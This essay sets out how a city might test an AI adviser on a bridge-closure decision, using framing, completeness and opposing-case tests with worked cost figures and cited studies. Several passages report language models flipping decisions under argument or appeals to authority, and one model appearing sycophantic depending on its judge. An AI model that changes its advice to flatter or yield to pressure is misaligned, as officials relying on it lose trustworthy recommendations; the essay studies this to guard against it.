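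A user who writes "I believe the bridge is unsafe" adds the fact that they believe it. Unlike a rewording with the same meaning, this can justify changing the recommendation.

How much the belief should change the adviser's estimate depends on who holds it. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the bridge is unsafe. A neutral engineer would call it unsafe 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't. If the engineer calls it unsafe, the adviser's estimate should rise to 63%. The contractor would call it unsafe 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it weren't. If only the contractor calls it unsafe, the estimate should rise to just 31%, because the contractor would say so almost regardless of the facts.

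Questions slanted in opposite directions, such as "What evidence supports closing the bridge?" and "What evidence counts against closing it?", should get different answers because they call for different evidence. The adviser is at fault only if its recommendation about the bridge also changes with the question.

A fair test uses a belief that carries no information. The tester could add "A visitor who knows nothing about bridges thinks this one is unsafe" to half the prompts, and the same sentence with "safe" instead of "unsafe" to the other half. The recommendation should be the same in both halves, apart from random variation. Replacing the visitor with a qualified engineer would show whether the adviser still responds to opinions that deserve some weight.

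### Who should write the test materials

An interested party can also spoil the tests. A contractor choosing the pairs for a framing test could pick cases so one-sided that no wording would change the answer. The city should therefore have someone with no stake in the result choose the cases and approve the pairs.

The second list of options is better written by someone with a different stake in the decision than by someone with no stake. The contractor has no reason to suggest a weight limit, but a haulage firm whose lorries are below the limit does. People who would lose from every listed option have the most reason to look for another.

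The opposing case should come from somebody who disagrees, but probably not about everything. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. The larger the difference, the more reason an adviser has to gather information, but the less of it they reveal. The best choice is an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. The city can limit the concealment by giving a second person access to the same file.

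Advisers with different opinions may still have the same information. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) describe a leader who must weigh an adviser with similar views, whose information may overlap with the leader's own, against a more biased adviser with independent information. An official who has read only the contractor's report learns little from even a trusted colleague who has read the same report.

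The problem is worse when one model produces the frames, the options and the opposing case. Fresh sessions aren't enough if they all receive the contractor's brief. If the contractor wrote there that repair is impossible, the model may not question it in any session. Each session should instead start from the inspection records, with instructions written by someone other than the contractor.

Separate sessions can also miss the same objection, just as they can miss the same options. Suppose a session misses the decisive objection to a plan 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, three sessions would all miss it in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. But suppose the model can't find the objection at all in 20% of cases, and each session misses it 12.5% of the time in the rest. One session still misses it 30% of the time overall, but all three now miss it in

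0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20% of cases.

A fourth session would hardly help. Kim and Torr likewise argue that in debates between models, agents with similar designs or training data reinforce one another's errors. At least one input should therefore come from a person, or from a model that the city has found to make different mistakes.

Whoever runs the adviser can also bias the result by choosing which answer to report. If the adviser recommends closure in 30% of runs, someone who wants closure and tries five times has an 83% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). The transcript of that run would look sound. To prevent this, the city should fix the number of runs in advance and have someone else keep the transcripts of all of them.

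## Applying the three tests to one decision

Suppose the city uses all three tests to decide whether to close a bridge, and nobody who gains from the decision writes the materials. This bridge is smaller than the one in the earlier cost table, so its costs are different. Closing it for a year would cost $1 million, mostly in detours. A collapse would cost $100 million, and the engineers' report gives a 2% chance of one during the year if the bridge stays open.

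### Three answers about the same bridge

Keeping the bridge open has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the adviser recommends closing it. The adviser makes the same recommendation whether the brief gives a 98 in 100 chance that the bridge will stand or a 2 in 100 chance that it will fail, so it passes the framing test.

A traffic engineer who hasn't seen the adviser's answer then lists the options and includes a weight limit. The limit costs 3 and cuts the chance of collapse to 0.4%, for a total of 3 + 0.004 × 1,000 = 7. The adviser switches to the weight limit.

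Before the city accepts this, a separate session reads the files and writes the strongest case against the limit. The session points out that the 2% figure dates from before the city sent heavy lorries over another crossing. The engineers check the dates and agree that the risk estimate should be a tenth as large.

| Option | Original brief | With the weight limit added | With the risk corrected |
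|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep open | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Weight limit | Not listed | 7 | 3.4 |
| Cheapest | Close | Weight limit | Keep open |

The figure of 3.4 depends on the limit still removing four-fifths of the risk. The limit may remove less now that the heaviest lorries have gone, but this doesn't affect the choice, because even a limit that removed all the risk would cost 3, which is more than keeping the bridge open would cost.

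Without the second and third tests, the city would have closed the bridge and paid $800,000 more than it needed to. The framing test did not reveal the missing option or the outdated risk figure, because both wordings listed the same two options and used the same figure.

In hindsight, the city could have skipped the weight limit and gone straight to the corrected figure. It couldn't have known that in advance, because the cheapest option depends on the risk. If *p* is the chance of collapse with the bridge open, the costs are 1,000*p* for keeping it open, 3 + 200*p* for the limit and 10 for closure:

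- Below 0.375%, keeping the bridge open is cheapest.
- Between 0.375% and 3.5%, the weight limit is cheapest.
- Above 3.5%, closure is cheapest.

The engineers' new estimate of 0.2% could therefore be almost twice as high without changing the decision.

### The order of the tests and when to repeat them

Starting with the framing test makes sense because software can run most of it. The city should also know whether the adviser's answer depends on the wording before it interprets a change caused by a new option.

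The completeness test should come before the opposing-case test because the strongest objection depends on which option is leading. An objection about ambulance detours is strong against closure, but it matters little once the weight limit has replaced closure as the leading option. The people who supply options and objections can still start work on the same day.

One pass through the tests is often not enough, because a new wording can suggest another option. "Close the bridge" and "stop all traffic from crossing the bridge" mean the same thing, but the second may prompt someone to ask about stopping only some of the traffic.

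An opposing case can also supply an option. Suppose somebody objects to keeping the bridge open because drivers may be ignoring the new lorry route. If there is a 10% chance that they are, and the risk is then back at 2%, keeping the bridge open costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 and the weight limit costs 0.9 × 3.4 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.76. The objection suggests counting the lorries first, at a cost of 0.1, and imposing the limit only if they have returned:

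0.1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.6

Counting first is now the best option, although nobody had listed it.

The city needs a new framing test each time the option set changes. An adviser may never waver between closing the bridge at a cost of 10 and leaving it open at a cost of 20, but it may waver between the limit and keeping the bridge open when they cost nearly the same. In a medical example from *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), four models approved pain treatment after surgery in nearly every case, so an audit of approvals would have found them stable. When the researchers kept the same cases but added a two-week prescription and "none" to the dosage options, agreement with the expert's choice fell by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting the models consult clinical guidelines reduced the fall to 0.14. Some loss is likely whenever a list includes more wrong options, but the fall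 shows that a stable result on one list doesn't carry over to a longer one.

Stability under rewording is also weak evidence of how an adviser will respond to an objection. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested language models acting as judges. The models changed 2 of 200 decisions when the researchers repeated the question and none when they asked again in neutral terms. When the researchers argued against the models' decisions, 49% flipped, and appeals to authority flipped 74%. In a second version, where the researchers chose which side to argue for without regard to the model's first answer, appeals to authority flipped 31.7%.

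The city can stop testing when a full round adds no better option, corrects no fact and leaves the choice unchanged. If the adviser returns to an option it had dropped, and no new fact or option explains the return, it is probably inconsistent and another round is unlikely to help.

### What the tests cost

A small framing test could use four wordings, two that give the chance of standing and two that give the chance of failing. Comparing the two wordings in each pair gives the paraphrase baseline. With ten runs of each wording, the test takes 40 runs. The city needs to run it on the original list, again after adding the weight limit and again after correcting the risk, which makes 120 runs. Running it once more after adding the option of counting lorries brings the total to 160.

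Ten runs of each wording are enough to catch only large effects. If all ten recommend closure, the adviser could still recommend something else about a quarter of the time. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit of ethical decisions, used 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 or more on its scale from 0 to 1. The city could use ten runs in the early rounds, when the options are likely to change anyway, and 30 in the last round.

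Staff time will probably cost more than the runs, since people have to approve the wordings, write an independent list and check the objections. The tests are worth their cost if:

chance that they change the decision × average saving when they do > cost of the tests

Suppose the tests cost $6,000 and have a 10% chance of changing the decision. To be worth running, they must save more than $60,000 on average when they do change it. They are easily worth running for the decision about the bridge, but not for the colour of its railings. A decision that the city can reverse next week also needs less testing than a demolition, because a mistake would cost less.

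When decisions are small and frequent, or must be made in seconds, like a dispatcher's choice of ambulance route, the city can test the adviser on a sample of past cases instead of testing every new one. Screening decisions for signs of bias first may not save much testing. McKinsey Quarterly's *Are you ready to decide?* offers executives a checklist for such screening, but it reports early research suggesting that about 75% of decisions need further measures. That estimate comes from a consultancy that advises on such decisions.

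### What a pass and a failure show

An adviser that always recommends closure would pass the framing test in all 120 runs, even after closure had become the most expensive option. Giving it the corrected risk figure reveals the problem, because its answer would not change. A decisive objection would reveal the same problem in the responsiveness test.

Passing all three tests doesn't show that the figures are right. Suppose the estimate of 1,000 for a collapse leaves out most of the harm to people, and the true figure is 10,000. Keeping the bridge open then costs 20, the limit costs 7 and closure costs 10, so the limit is best. If nobody questions the estimate, the adviser will still recommend keeping the bridge open, however the question is worded, and even with a full list of options and a well-argued opposing case. *RAudit* (2026), which tested a protocol for auditing models' reasoning,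 found 51 problems about cause and effect that no intervention corrected in any model. The models' reasoning had a valid structure but led to biased conclusions, and checking whether the reasoning matches the answer can't correct a mistake they share.

A pass also depends on who marks the test. *RAudit* used one model to judge how others responded to criticism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, seemed to tell good criticism from bad when a weaker model judged it, but seemed sycophantic when a stronger one did. If the city uses a model to mark the test, it should have engineers mark some of the same answers.

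Failing the framing test may do little harm. When there is a 10% chance that the lorries have returned, keeping the bridge open costs 3.8 and the limit costs 3.76. If only those options are left, an adviser that switches between them when the wording changes fails the test, but picking the worse one adds only 0.04, or $4,000. An adviser that switches between keeping the bridge open at 2 and closing it at 10 costs the city an extra $800,000 each time it picks closure. The two advisers could have the same flip rate, so the city should record the difference in cost with each flip.

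### What to do with each result

| Test | Proceed if | Repair and test again if | Hand over to a person if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The choice stays the same, or changes only between options with nearly equal costs | A standard sentence giving both figures might remove the difference | The choice still changes between options with very different costs |
| Completeness | An independent list adds nothing much better | The list adds a better option with a known cost | Every option breaks a requirement, or nobody can cost a promising new one |
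| Opposing case | The objection was on file before the decision and doesn't change the best option | The objection corrects a fact or a cost | The objection would be decisive but nobody can check it in time, or the adviser ignores a decisive fact |

The city should decide what counts as "nearly equal" before it sees any results. For this bridge it might choose $20,000, so a switch between 3.8 and 3.76 would not delay the decision.

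Fixing one fault can cause another. *CogBias* (2026) tried prompts meant to reduce bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts raised the models' independence from the order of the options by 40.5%, but lowered accuracy on tests of biased judgement by 4.4%. After changing a prompt, the city should therefore repeat all three tests, including any the adviser had already passed.

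When the city hands the decision to a person, that person should get the costs, the options, the objections and the test results, with the risk worded both ways. They should also have the authority to order a lorry count or another inspection, since many unresolved cases need new facts more than another opinion. Writing down a provisional view before seeing the adviser's recommendation would help, because people tend to defer to an AI that is usually right.

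Even a thorough file can mislead its readers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes a system that checks the points on which several AI agents disagree. The paper warns that users may trust a structured audit too much because it can look more reliable than a simple vote. The system can still fail when the agents share an error or none of them has thought of the right answer. The paper advises extra verification or human oversight when the stakes are high.

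### Two earlier methods for human decisions

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011), in *Before You Make That Big Decision*, give executives 12 questions to ask about a recommendation from their staff. Several of them overlap with the tests for AI advisers:

- Did anybody on the team disagree, and did the team explore the disagreement properly?
- Did the team consider credible alternatives, and when did it discard them?
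- Where did the numbers come from, and who suggested the first one?
- Is the worst case bad enough?

Asking about alternatives might have led the city to the weight limit, and asking about the numbers might have exposed the old risk figure. For the worst case, the recommended method is a premortem, in which the team imagines that the plan has failed and writes the story of how. This is one way to produce an opposing case.

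None of the 12 questions tests whether an equivalent description would lead to the same recommendation. This is hard to test on a team, because people who have answered one version remember it when they read the other, but an AI adviser can answer each version in a fresh session.

Kahneman and colleagues want the reviewer to be completely independent of the team that made the recommendation. An executive who picks team members for their known views, or reveals a preference early, has in effect joined the team. A city official who writes a preference into the adviser's prompt has done the same. The checklist is meant for important, recurring decisions, such as large capital expenditures, and Kahneman and colleagues warn against using only parts of it.

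The same three authors published the Mediating Assessments Protocol in 2019, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They compare a strategic option to a job candidate. An interviewer who chats freely soon forms an overall impression, whereas a structured interview rates one quality at a time. Sydney Business Insights' *making better decisions every time* describes three steps:

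1. Define the separate assessments in advance.
2. Make each one independently, using facts.
3. Only then make the overall judgement.

In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said an essential purpose of the method was "to delay intuition". *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein, adds that assessors should compare each case with similar ones where possible. One engineer might rank the bridge in the top 10% of the city's bridges for risk of collapse, while someone else rates the effect on ambulances. Neither would see the other's rating before the decision meeting.

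Separate assessments could stop one vivid phrase from influencing every part of the decision. They could also make an old figure easier to spot, since somebody has to examine the risk separately. But the published steps are for evaluating a plan that has already been proposed. They don't include a search for missing options or require anyone to argue against the leading one.

The evidence for both methods is indirect. The 2011 article describes three executives, under changed names, who avoided serious problems by questioning their teams' proposals. It also cites a McKinsey study in which companies that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. *The case for behavioral strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010) is the source of that figure. It surveyed managers about 1,048 past decisions and 17 practices used in making them, including discussing major uncertainties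 and hearing views that contradicted the senior leader's. Among the 673 decisions with data on returns, those in the top quarter for process quality returned 6.9 percentage points more than those in the bottom quarter.

The survey shows an association, and managers may remember the process behind a successful decision as better than it was. Lovallo and Sibony tried to limit this bias by asking about results only at the end. Well-run companies may also have both better processes and better investments. The survey couldn't have tested the checklist, which came later. No experiment seems to have tested the full checklist or the full protocol.

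Experiments on other combinations give mixed results. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Of these, 32 tried to change how people think, for example by asking them to consider the opposite, 62 changed how the choice was presented, and only 6 did both. Training people to articulate their priorities improved a transport decision when paired with a visual display, but in another experiment, training combined with a change to the structure of the decision didn't have the desired effect. Only two of the 100 experiments involved groups, although committees make many of the decisions these methods are meant to improve.

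### Trials of combined checks on AI decisions

No published trial appears to have used all three tests together on an AI system's decisions. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) proposes a protocol for high-stakes decisions that people make with AI, and describes how to test it. People would face matched scenarios with the full protocol, with a model but no protocol, or with no AI. Researchers would compare the groups' errors, catastrophic failures, reversals and time taken. If these didn't differ meaningfully, the claim that the protocol changes decisions would fail.

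*DeFrame* (2026) shows how to measure the effect of each part of a combined remedy, though only for framing. The remedy has a model consider a differently framed version of the question, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise its first answer. The researchers added the parts one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, the gap between framings fell from 3.08 without the remedy to 2.44 with revision alone, 1.92 with revision and guidelines, and 1.67 with all three parts. Only the full version reduced the gap consistently across the tests. The tests measured social bias in a small model, so they don't show how much the method would help with a decision about a bridge.

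A trial could compare all eight combinations of the three tests, from none to all three. With 100 decisions that have known costs and ten runs of each, it would need 8,000 final recommendations, compared with the 39,975 decisions in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. The main measure should be the cost of the chosen options rather than the flip rate. The trial would also need a comparison group that puts the same computing and staff time into ordinary analysis, since more work might improve any procedure.
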